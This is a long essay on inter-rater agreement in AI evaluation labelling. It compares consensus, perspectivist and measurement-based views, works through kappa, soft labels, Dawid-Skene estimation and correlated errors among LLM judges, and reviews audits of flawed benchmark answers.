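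The argument about minorities also depends on how much disagreement follows group lines. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of over 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) conclude that this varies by task. For example, political and racial attitudes are related to judgements of toxicity, but demographic attributes do not consistently explain differences in judging sentiment or word similarity. Fleisig and colleagues report that in one study of hate speech, race helped predict disagreement but gender and education did not, while raters' social media use and their opinions about online toxicity helped a great deal. A team that recruits a demographically balanced panel may therefore still miss the differences among raters that predict disagreement.

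High agreement can also result from how raters are paid. Munir and colleagues report that crowd workers often avoid giving their own view because clients reject, and don't pay for, work that differs from what they expect. Some of the agreement in such a dataset would then come from workers guessing what the client wants.

### Two replies with the same label

Suppose ten physicians label two chatbot replies. In one, the chatbot tells a user who has mentioned kidney disease to take ibuprofen every day for months, and all ten physicians mark it unsafe. The other reply is about taking ibuprofen for a few days for a sore knee, and six mark it unsafe while four mark it safe.

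| | Daily use with kidney disease | A few days for a sore knee |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians marking it unsafe | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Majority label | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Soft label | 100% unsafe | 60% unsafe |
| Pairs of physicians who agree | 45 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Chance that three new physicians would vote "safe" | 0% | 35% |

The last row assumes that the wider profession would split as these ten physicians did. If so, a team that hired only three physicians would have published the opposite gold label for the sore-knee reply about one time in three. Scored against the majority labels of all ten, an automatic judge that called both replies safe would lose one point for each, even though four of the ten physicians also called the sore-knee reply safe and none called the other reply safe.

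The soft label, which is the distribution of the raters' answers, preserves the difference between the two replies but does not show who disagreed. Suppose the panel had five kidney specialists and five general practitioners, and the six "unsafe" votes came from all the specialists and one general practitioner. The specialists may be thinking of the patients they treat after ordinary painkillers have damaged their kidneys, and the general practitioners of the many patients who take ibuprofen without trouble. A developer who knows how the two groups voted can, for example, ask the specialists what the chatbot should have checked. To see this split, the team needs the unaggregated labels and a record of who gave each one.

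For these reasons, perspectivists ask teams to publish every rater's label, report soft labels, and break results down by rater group when the groups are large enough. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no task. Fleisig and colleagues recommend telling raters what the labels are for, giving them an "unsure" option, and capping how many items one person can label so that a few prolific raters do not dominate the data. They also recommend using disagreement to find confusing instructions, so a perspectivist team may revise its rubric as often as a strict one, but it stops when the remaining disagreement no longer comes from confusion.

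Keeping annotators' individual votes need not make a model worse at predicting the majority label. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five people judge whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an argument with an unstated part. A model trained to predict the spread of votes captured disagreement better than their other models and predicted the majority label just as well.

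### Scoring agreed and disputed items separately

Some teams go further than majority voting and delete the items on which raters disagreed. This makes the labels look cleaner but changes what the evaluation measures. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) shows how much can depend on the disputed items.

Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in that dialect was sexist, using written guidelines with examples. The raters were unanimous on 65.9% of comments and split two to one on the rest. Fleiss's kappa was 0.53. Bazaid and Zubiaga then used 1,347 of the comments to test several models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and two smaller Arabic models that they had trained on the majority labels.

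These three models were wrong on 9–23% of the unanimous comments and 30–45% of the disputed ones, depending on the model and the dialect. About 31% of the test comments were disputed, so a model that is wrong on 15% of the unanimous comments and 35% of the disputed ones would have an overall error rate of 21%. Deleting the disputed comments would lower that to 15% without improving the model. Bazaid and Zubiaga mention an earlier dataset of Algerian comments that kept only those on which all three raters agreed.

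When three raters split two to one, one of them disagrees with the gold label by definition, so a rater picked at random would be "wrong" a third of the time. The models did about as well on the disputed comments, so their higher error rate there does not show that they understood those comments badly. An error on a unanimous comment is stronger evidence against a model, which is a good reason to report the error rates for disputed and unanimous comments separately.

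The separate scores also showed that models with similar overall scores tended to make different errors. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the sexist and non-sexist comments, and the better of the two smaller models scored 0.77. But GPT-5.6 Terra made most of its errors by calling comments sexist, including 51–59% of those that only one rater in three had called sexist. The smaller models tended to make the opposite error and missed 31–56% of the comments that two raters in three had called sexist. A company choosing a moderation system would want to know which error each model tends to make.

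Some of these "errors" matched the minority vote. Among the misclassified comments that Bazaid and Zubiaga examined, 19 disparaged women in general, but most of the raters had voted "not sexist". In 14 of those 19 cases, one rater had called the comment sexist. Other errors matched no rater's vote. GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged 35 comments of religious or modesty advice that the smaller models classified correctly, and all three raters had called 23 of those not sexist.

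Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The raters scored between 95% and 100% on hidden test comments with clear answers, and when they saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. Based on the published split, any two raters disagreed on about 23% of comments, so if the repeated comments were typical, raters disagreed with one another more than three times as often as with themselves. This consistency doesn't rule out error, because a rater can misread a guideline the same way each time. The three Moroccan raters called between 33% and 55% of comments sexist, and a rubric with a clearer threshold might have brought them closer together.

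*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) grouped labels by question rather than by item, according to how much raters agreed. People had answered five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed. Alpha was above 0.667 for whether a post was political and whether it concerned an election in Saxony, and below 0.667 for whether it was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking. The 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 did about equally well on the two questions above 0.667, but the smaller version came much closer to the raters' split on intolerance. Grouping by question is cruder than grouping by item, because a post that divided the raters on whether it was political is still counted as one they agreed on.

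### Relativism, careless work and the need to choose

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. A label shows what a rater honestly thinks, which is a fact about the rater, not the text. Valette compares perspectivism to the postmodern idea that there are many equally valid truths, but grants that perspectivists do not propose alternative scientific facts.

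Whether a week of ibuprofen will harm someone with kidney disease does not depend on how ten physicians vote, which is a good objection to Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth is relative. But a team that publishes a 6–4 split is only reporting that the physicians disagreed, which is true whichever side is right. The team accepts relativism if it then treats both labels as correct because people sincerely chose them.

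Perspectivists therefore need a way to tell when a single label is enough. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) offer one in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* An item is ambiguous if it lacks information that a rater needs, and polyphonic if people can understand it fully and still hold different valid views. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because its meaning is clear, but people differ on whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. An item that is neither can have one correct label, even in a task that people generally consider subjective.

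The disagreement over the ibuprofen reply is probably of both kinds. Some physicians would change their answer if they learned that the user had healthy kidneys, so that part of the disagreement comes from ambiguity. Others might still think a chatbot should always ask, and more facts about this user would not settle that. A soft label of 60% unsafe combines the two kinds of disagreement. Khurana and colleagues examined the evaluations in 64 papers and found that researchers have paid little attention to the distinction.

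Someone also has to decide which differences are legitimate. Fleisig and colleagues describe a painting of a bird, which a rater could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They admit that perspectivists usually leave such limits unstated, and they want researchers to set them openly. This brings them closer to the strict view, because whoever sets the limits has much the same job as a policy owner.

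Valette also objects that variation may come from bad working conditions. Labelling is tedious, repetitive and poorly paid, and tired people make mistakes that a perspectivist might preserve as points of view. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. If raters are that inconsistent with themselves, a good deal of the disagreement between them is likely to be noise.

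Perspectivists do not have to accept every label. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing careless raters by checking whether they contradict themselves or fail items with obvious answers, instead of checking whether they disagree with others. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, then flag workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are over 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. But if a panel includes only one member of a minority, that person could look much like a careless worker. Cabitza and colleagues list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem and ask when it is possible at all. Researchers have since tried methods that need their own examination.

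The most practical objection is that a developer must pick one behaviour even when annotators disagree. A chatbot either sends a reply or doesn't, and a moderation system either removes a comment or leaves it up. Fleisig and colleagues accept this, but argue that a team can still choose when annotators disagree, and should do so explicitly instead of defaulting to a majority vote. Whose opinions should count depends on the task. It would be unreasonable to count the opinions of people without medical training on a medical question, but every member's view matters when setting the rules of an online community.

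Knowing why raters disagree can also help a developer find a reply that satisfies more of them. If the specialists object because the chatbot never asked about kidney disease, and the general practitioners want it to reassure the many people who can safely take ibuprofen, the chatbot could ask about kidney disease and then reassure users who say they don't have it. The majority label "unsafe" alone would not have led the developer to that reply. When no such reply exists, a developer might block any reply that at least three in ten physicians call unsafe, reasoning that a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary warning. That rule would block the sore-knee reply even if two of the six physicians who objected changed their minds, which would change the majority label to "safe".

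## The case that correctness must be measured separately from consistency

Some evaluation questions have a right answer, such as whether a reply contains a false statement about ibuprofen. For these, a team needs to know how often its labels are correct. The measurement view treats raters as fallible instruments and their agreement as one clue about how often they err. The value of that clue depends on what kind of errors they make, so the team has to measure correctness separately.

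Kappa compares raters only with one another, so inferring accuracy from it requires assumptions. Consistency is easy to confuse with correctness, though, and Craggs and Wood (2005) mention a manual for labelling recorded telephone conversations that describes kappa as a way to "assess labelling accuracy". The easiest way to see how much the inference depends on its assumptions is to start from a known accuracy and calculate the kappa.

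### From accuracy to agreement

Suppose half of a set of outputs are safe and half are unsafe. Two raters each give the correct label with probability $a$, whichever label is correct. Their errors are independent, so on outputs with the same correct label, one rater's mistake is no guide to whether the other made one too. With only two labels, the raters match when both are right and also when both are wrong:

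$$P_o = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Each rater uses each label half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5, and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{a^2 + (1-a)^2 - 0.5}{0.5} = (2a-1)^2$$

If $a$ is a rater's accuracy, $2a-1$ is 0 for a rater who flips a coin and 1 for a rater who is always right. Kappa is the square of $2a-1$, so it falls quickly as accuracy drops.

| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement between two raters | Kappa | Accuracy of a majority of five |
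|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0.64 | 99.1% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.49 | 97.3% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 0.36 | 94.2% |
| 70% | 58.0% | 0.16 | 83.7% |

Raters who are each 85% accurate have a kappa of 0.49, which is too low for even tentative conclusions under the stricter convention. Yet if five of them vote, the majority is right 97% of the time. A team that rejected these raters because of their kappa would lose a source of very good labels.

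Kappa is lower when one label is rare. Two raters who are each 90% accurate have a kappa of 0.64 on balanced data, but only about 0.25 if 95% of the outputs are safe. The lower figure reflects a real problem with relying on either rater alone, since only about a third of the outputs that one rater marks unsafe are actually unsafe. But when a majority of five such raters marks an output unsafe, they are right about 86% of the time.

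By the formula, a kappa of 0.80 means each rater is about 95% accurate, but only if the raters make independent errors and are right more often than not. Because the formula contains a square, raters who are 15% accurate have the same kappa as raters who are 85% accurate. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives the extreme case of two raters who always choose the wrong one of two labels and so agree perfectly.

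### When raters share a misreading

Raters can easily misunderstand a rubric in the same way. Suppose the medical lead writes a rubric in which a chatbot reply is "safe" only if its statements are accurate and it asks a question the lead considers essential. Of 100 replies, 50 contain a false statement. The other 50 are accurate, but 30 of them leave out the question. Two raters think "safe" only requires accurate statements. Each follows that reading 95% of the time, and their slips are independent.

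Two raters who share a misreading agree on 90.5% of the 100 replies, and their kappa is 0.81. On the 70 replies where the misreading happens to give the right label, each rater labels 66.5 correctly on average. On the other 30, a rater is right only after making a mistake in applying the misreading, which adds an average of 1.5 correct labels. Each rater's accuracy is therefore 68%. Adding raters with the same misreading barely helps. The majority vote of five is right 70% of the time, and no larger panel can do better.

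The raters with a kappa of 0.49 were more accurate than these two, both individually and as a panel. A high coefficient is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for correct labels, as Passonneau and Carpenter also conclude. In both cases, the strict view is still correct that the average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. This minimum is 4.75% for the raters who misread the rubric, whose true error rate is 32%, and 12.75% for the independent raters, whose true rate is 15%. The bound is therefore informative only when the raters rarely make the same mistake.

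Raters can also make the same mistakes without misreading anything, because some items are hard for everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

Language models that act as raters share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority answer of 100 people. Individual models were right 64–72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the panel's majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, according to a simulation that allowed for some pairs being harder than others. The majority vote's actual accuracy was 72.0%, barely higher than the best single model's 71.8%.

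To express this as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If $k$ raters' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent raters. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

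Agreement between the models was still informative. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority label when at least one model dissented. But a team that assumed the models' errors were independent would have expected only about 0.02% of unanimous labels to be wrong, when in fact 9.1% were.

Some of these "errors" were probably defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, as a perspectivist could object. But the models' errors were also correlated on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes there. On a separate test with fixed correct answers, in which the models chose the better of two replies, it was equivalent to 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation on the sentence task. Newer models may share fewer errors, but a team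 would have to measure that.

### Averaging several raters

The five raters who were each 85% accurate produced good labels because their errors partly cancelled. For numerical scores that a team averages, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of this effect. If a single rater's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ comparable raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

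Suppose one rater's reliability is 0.27. Then 27% of the variance in individual scores comes from real differences between the outputs and 73% comes from the raters and noise. Averaging three raters' scores leaves the 27 unchanged and divides the 73 by three, so the reliability of the average is 27 / (27 + 24.3), or about 0.53. Ten raters bring it to 0.79, and eleven bring it to 0.80.

Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers who publish averaged labels should report how reliable the averages are, not only how well individual raters agree. Their example is WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. Researchers who use it rely only on the average ratings. Wong and Paritosh had two new sets of crowd workers rate the pairs again, with 13 ratings per pair in each set. Alpha between the two sets was 0.574 for single ratings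 and 0.940 for the 13-person averages.

A strict reader of the first figure would reject the benchmark, but the second shows that a new panel would reproduce its scores closely. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both, because the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the second figure describes the data people use. They also found that the Spearman-Brown formula, given only two ratings per pair, predicted the reliability of the larger averages very well, so a team can estimate from a small pilot how many raters it needs.

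Wong and Paritosh know of no general formula for the reliability of majority votes, which are more common than averages in pass-or-fail evaluations. A team can instead estimate it by having a second panel label the same items or by resampling the labels it already has. If there are two equally common labels and raters make errors independently, kappa can be calculated directly. For example, if every rater is 85% accurate, the majority labels from two separate panels of five would have a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.49 for any two individual raters.

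The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything the raters' scores have in common as a real difference between the items. If the raters who misread "safe" scored each reply 1 or 0, the formula would give the average of five such raters a reliability of about 0.96. This correctly predicts that another five people with the same misreading would produce nearly the same scores, but the scores would still be wrong for nearly all of the 30 replies that left out the essential question.

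### Estimating each rater's errors

Averages and majority votes count every rater equally. A team could do better if it knew how often each rater made each kind of mistake, but learning this seems to require the correct labels it is trying to find. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate the error rates and the correct labels together. They studied patient records, where several doctors may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one.

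The model has three unknowns: the correct label of each item, the prevalence of each label, and a table for each rater with the probability of each response given the correct label. For a safety label, a rater's table contains the chance that they say "unsafe" when the output is unsafe and the chance that they say it when the output is safe. The software estimates all three unknowns in a loop.

1. It starts with a guess about the correct labels, usually each item's share of the votes. If four of five raters marked an output unsafe, the output starts with an 80% probability of being unsafe.
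2. It treats those probabilities as correct and estimates the prevalence of each label and each rater's table. A rater who often says "unsafe" about outputs that are probably safe gets a high false alarm rate.
3. It uses the prevalence and the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes's rule. The probability that an item's correct label is $k$ is proportional to the prevalence of $k$, multiplied by the probability that each rater would respond as they did if $k$ were correct:

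$$\Pr(z_i = k \mid y) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the correct label of item $i$, $\pi_k$ is the prevalence of label $k$, $y_{ij}$ is the label rater $j$ gave the item, and $\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ is the entry in that rater's table for giving this label when $k$ is correct.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the model assigns a different label from the one most annotators chose. The table below restates it as a safety evaluation in which 20% of outputs are unsafe.

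| Rater | Says "unsafe" when the output is unsafe | Says "unsafe" when the output is safe | Label for this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Safe |

If the output is unsafe, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If it is safe, the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that the output is unsafe is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three raters marked it unsafe. Those two raters often raise false alarms, and the third rarely misses an unsafe output. Unsafe outputs are also uncommon, but even if they made up half the data, the probability would be about 34%, and the third rater's label would still be more likely to be correct.

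The model can still use labels from a biased rater. A very strict physician may disagree with everyone else and have low accuracy, but when that physician calls an output safe, it very probably is. A rater who says "unsafe" 90% of the time for safe and unsafe outputs alike has no effect on the result. A single agreement coefficient would be low for both raters.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on a project to label the meanings of words in sentences. Trained students had labelled about 1,000 sentences for each word. Most sentences were labelled by only one student, but several students had labelled a sample of 100 to check agreement. Alpha for the 45 words ranged from 0.02 to 0.85, and for 20 of them it was below 0.50. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from untrained crowd workers and fitted the model. For 42 of the 45 words, it gave 80% of the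 sentences a label with an estimated probability above 0.99. Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

This is good evidence that low agreement between individuals need not prevent a team from getting usable labels. The model also shows which labels are doubtful, which a coefficient for the whole dataset can't do. But the 0.99 is the model's estimate, and the study had no answer key to check it against. Such estimates quickly become extreme when there are many raters. If 20 raters are each 70% accurate and split 13 to 7 between two equally common labels, the model gives the majority label a probability of 99.4%. A perspectivist would see the same split as about a third of the raters disagreeing. The near-certainty comes from assuming that one label is correct and that the raters err independently.

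Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that their model would have been more realistic if it had included item difficulty. Many raters in their data also probably shared a confusion about the verb "meet". For 19% of the sentences with that verb, a student chose the dictionary sense "fill or meet a want or need" while the largest group of crowd workers chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary removed the sense that the crowd preferred. More crowd labels would have increased the model's confidence without showing that the two senses overlapped.

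The model cannot detect errors that all the raters share. If it had labels from several raters who misread "safe", it would estimate that each was 95% accurate and give the wrong label a probability near 1 for most of the 30 incomplete replies. The data would look the same if the raters' reading were correct.

The model did not improve the accuracy of Kohli's panel either. On the sentence task, its labels were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. Kohli also weighted the panel's models by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing some of the correct answers. This weighted vote was right 72.2% of the time, still far below the 94% predicted for independent errors.

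With two raters and two labels, the data contain only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (one prevalence and two error rates for each rater), so a team needs at least three raters or an extra assumption. Swapping the two labels throughout also fits the data equally well, so a team cannot tell from the model alone whether most raters are right or most are wrong. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide to fitting the model in statistical software, therefore recommends starting assumptions that favour raters who do better than chance.

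### Errors with a pattern

In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta describe the simulations in which patterned disagreement did more harm than random disagreement at the same kappa. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, so they knew the correct label for each item. They then added errors to produce 200 versions of the data, with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a classifier on 2,000 of the items and scored it on the other 1,000, once against the labels with errors and once against the correct ones.

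When the errors were random, the classifier scored higher against the correct labels than against the noisy ones. It had learned the real relationship despite the noise, and it lost points where the test labels were wrong. A researcher with only the noisy labels would have underestimated the classifier's performance.

The result reversed when the simulated rater overused one label. The classifier learned to overuse it too, so it matched the test labels partly by repeating the rater's mistakes. When the real relationship was very strong, this inflated the measured score only at kappas below about 0.55. With weaker relationships, it also inflated the score at kappas that researchers commonly accept, and with the weakest, it could do so even above 0.8.

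Reidsma and Carletta were studying classifiers, but the same difference between random and systematic errors matters when people label a chatbot's replies. Suppose one chatbot is unsafe 10% of the time and another 20%. If raters make random errors on 15% of replies in each direction, the measured rates will be about 22% and 29%. Both rates are too high and the gap between them is too small, but a large enough sample will still show which chatbot is safer. Now suppose the raters make no random errors but dislike short replies. The safer chatbot's replies are short, so the raters wrongly mark an additional 15% of them unsafe. Its measured rate is then 25%, against 20% for the other chatbot, and it will look less safe however many replies the team collects. Kappa would be high in this second case because the raters share the dislike.

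Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise researchers to spend less effort on the overall agreement figure and more on the disputed items. If two raters' labels on those items are statistically associated, the disagreement has a pattern. This test needs at least three possible labels, because with two, the raters' labels on a disputed item are always opposites. A team with pass-or-fail labels can check which rater was stricter on the disputed items. Neither check reveals a pattern that both raters share, because they agree on the items it affects.

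### Checking against an outside standard

To find shared errors, a team needs information that did not come from the raters. For a medical chatbot, it could draw a random sample of labelled replies, including ones on which the raters agreed, and check each factual claim against the clinical literature. It can also create items with known answers, for example by inserting a false statement into an accurate reply.

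The team needs a trusted standard only for a sample of the labels, so Krippendorff's observation that such a standard leaves little reason to collect labels is a weaker objection here. The sample does have to be reasonably large. If 80 of 100 checked labels are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is still about 72% to 88%.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much a check like this can add. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist, and knew which points each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, judged whether each point was present and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items that measures how consistently the checklist points separate strong answers from weak ones. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts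 and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

So a judge that never made a mistake would have received almost the same middling score as the model. Zhu attributes the similarity partly to coincidence, because the model's errors clustered in a way that raised its coefficient. But simulations showed that KR-20 could range from 0.01 to 0.68 at the model's actual error rate, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 shares a weakness with kappa and the intraclass correlation, which is that it depends on the mix of items as well as on the people or models rating them, although it does not measure agreement between raters.

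Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones was much more useful. The model was wrong on 4.7% of them, nearly always because it accepted a point that was absent. It accepted 10.4% of absent points and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. With these results, a team could rewrite those five lines and would know that the model's scores were slightly too high.

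The measurement view is less useful when a question has no factual answer, such as whether a chatbot must always ask about kidney disease. A team can measure accuracy on such questions only against a policy owner's rulings.

### Where the three views part

Given a kappa of 0.49, a team that held the strict view would revise the rubric, a perspectivist team would publish the spread of labels, and a team that held the measurement view would check a sample for errors before deciding what to do. The teams differ partly in their aims, but much of their disagreement depends on factual questions.

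It is an open question whether agreement tracks correctness in practice. Defenders of the strict view concede that high agreement does not guarantee correct labels, but a team that stops checking once kappa passes a threshold is assuming that labels raters agree on are usually correct. Agreement should track correctness when raters err independently, and much less when they share misreadings. To find out whether independent errors or shared misreadings are more common, researchers have to verify labels that raters agreed on, preferably without seeing those labels first.

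The views also differ on whether a better rubric removes disagreement. The strict view expects that it usually will. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, more precise guidelines can lead raters to agree on labels they do not believe. On the measurement view, a rise in kappa after a rubric rewrite is an improvement only if accuracy has not fallen.

Some disagreement remains even after a careful rewrite. If each item has one correct label, as the strict view and the Dawid-Skene model both assume, this disagreement is error, but perspectivists hold that much of it is not error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) allows for either possibility in a statistical framework that separates the effects of the item, the rater and the occasion.

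## Do raters who agree give correct labels?

To test whether agreed labels are correct, researchers need a judge who did not produce the labels and does not know who did. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 2,560 messages from schoolteachers' conversations with an AI platform.

Three trained coders labelled teachers' messages by what each teacher wanted, using a rubric of 72 codes such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could have any number of codes and had about two on average. Five language models labelled the same messages using definitions the coders had written.

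Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of codes that both raters chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one rater marks "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another marks "Grading" and "Learning Standards Alignment", they share one code out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. The measure ignores codes that neither rater chose. This matters with 72 codes, because two raters who each chose two codes, with none in common, would still match on the other 68.

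The human coders' average overlap with one another was 0.52, and their overlap with the models was 0.30. The coders had discussed borderline cases in three rounds of practice, so some of their agreement may reflect shared understandings that the written definitions left out. Although lower overlap is usually taken to mean worse performance, the models may not have been worse at the task.

An education researcher with teaching experience then compared 855 pairs of code sets, each pair for the same message, without knowing their source. The expert could prefer either set, call both adequate or call neither adequate. In the 555 pairs comparing a human coder with a model, the expert chose a winner in 515 and preferred the human's codes in 265 of those 515 (51.5%).

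| Model | Overlap with human coders | Decided pairs in which the expert preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

The even split is an average over stronger and weaker models. With GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 excluded, the expert preferred the other three models' codes in 55% of decided pairs. Overlap with the human coders separated those two models from the other three, so it was somewhat useful for identifying weak models. But it did not indicate that the expert would like the best models' codes at least as much as the human coders' codes.

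### Where the expert sided with the models

For each code that appeared in only one of the two sets, Liu and colleagues also counted how often the expert preferred the set that contained it.

| Code | When only the model applied it | When only the human applied it |
|---|---|---|
| ELA (English language arts) Skills Development | 61% | 30% |
| Entire Lesson Planning | 56% | 32% |
| Unit Planning | 79% | 0 of 3 cases |
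| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 65% | 23% |
| Tiered Scaffolding | 27% | 86% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | 21% | 75% |
| Multimedia Use for Instruction | 35% | 71% |

The human coders agreed with each other about as well as usual on the codes for language arts, lesson planning and unit planning, with overlaps of 0.48 to 0.56, but the expert sided with the models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared an overly cautious reading of these codes and applied them too rarely. That would explain why the expert liked the codes that the models added, but not why the expert usually preferred the model's set when a human had applied the code and the model had not. The coders and the expert seem to have disagreed about where these codes belong, as well as how often to use them.

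The expert agreed with the humans rather than the models on codes such as "Tiered Scaffolding", which applies when a teacher wants support at different levels. Teachers often don't state that aim, and the models tended to apply the code where the expert did not.

These results are weaker evidence against human consensus than they appear. Each comparison involved one coder and one model, and with an overlap of about 0.5, the coders disagreed with each other on many messages. The other two coders may have agreed with the model in some of the contested cases. A more direct test would count the codes that all three coders applied and the expert rejected.

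### Could the expert have been guessing?

The study had only one verifier, so a "better" set of codes means the set this person preferred. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the coders. Guessing, even on some of the pairs, would also have pushed the result towards an even split. Suppose the human codes were really better in 60% of pairs and the expert recognised the better set 70% of the time. The expert would then prefer the human codes in 54% of pairs, which is within the study's 95% interval of 47.0% to 55.9%. The even split is therefore poor evidence that the human and model codes were equally good.

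The differences between models are better evidence that the expert was not guessing. If the expert had chosen at random, a spread this wide across the five models would occur only about 0.3% of the time. But an expert who simply preferred longer lists of codes would have ranked the models in much the same way. GPT-4o gave no codes to 40.7% of messages, compared with 2.2% for the human coders, while the three models that did best applied more codes per message than the humans did.

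The results for individual codes count against that habit, since the expert often preferred the set without "Tiered Scaffolding" when a model had added it. But the median code had only 18 contested pairs. If the expert had chosen at random, 18 pairs would split 13 to 5 or more unevenly about 10% of the time, so around seven of the 72 codes could look that lopsided by chance.

Liu and colleagues found that the expert had no significant preference for whichever set came first. They also ran four of the models a second time, and the models reproduced between 71% and 99% of their code sets exactly. But the paper does not report showing the expert any pair twice, so the expert's consistency is unknown. Fifty repeated pairs would have given a rough estimate of it, and a second verifier would have shown whether someone else shared the expert's preferences.

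### Wrong answers that passed expert review

Questions with a factual answer allow a stricter test, because later reviewers can work out the answer and compare it with the one experts approved. Several audits of AI benchmarks have done this. They seldom report a kappa for the original reviewers, but the author and at least one other expert had accepted each approved answer.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem by the time *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the set, and second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then checked the flags. The changelog in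 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the dataset.

The dataset had grown since 2024, and some of the corrections may have been minor, so the two error rates are not strictly comparable. Still, the second reviews seem to have missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so a second reviewer who spends much less time is likely to miss the same mistakes as the first.

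OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that software tests grade automatically. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to filter out unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the surviving tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a programmer could fix the problem and still fail.

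OpenAI had picked those 138 tasks because one of its models kept failing them, and a model will fail tasks that reject correct work. So the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, although three experts had approved every task.

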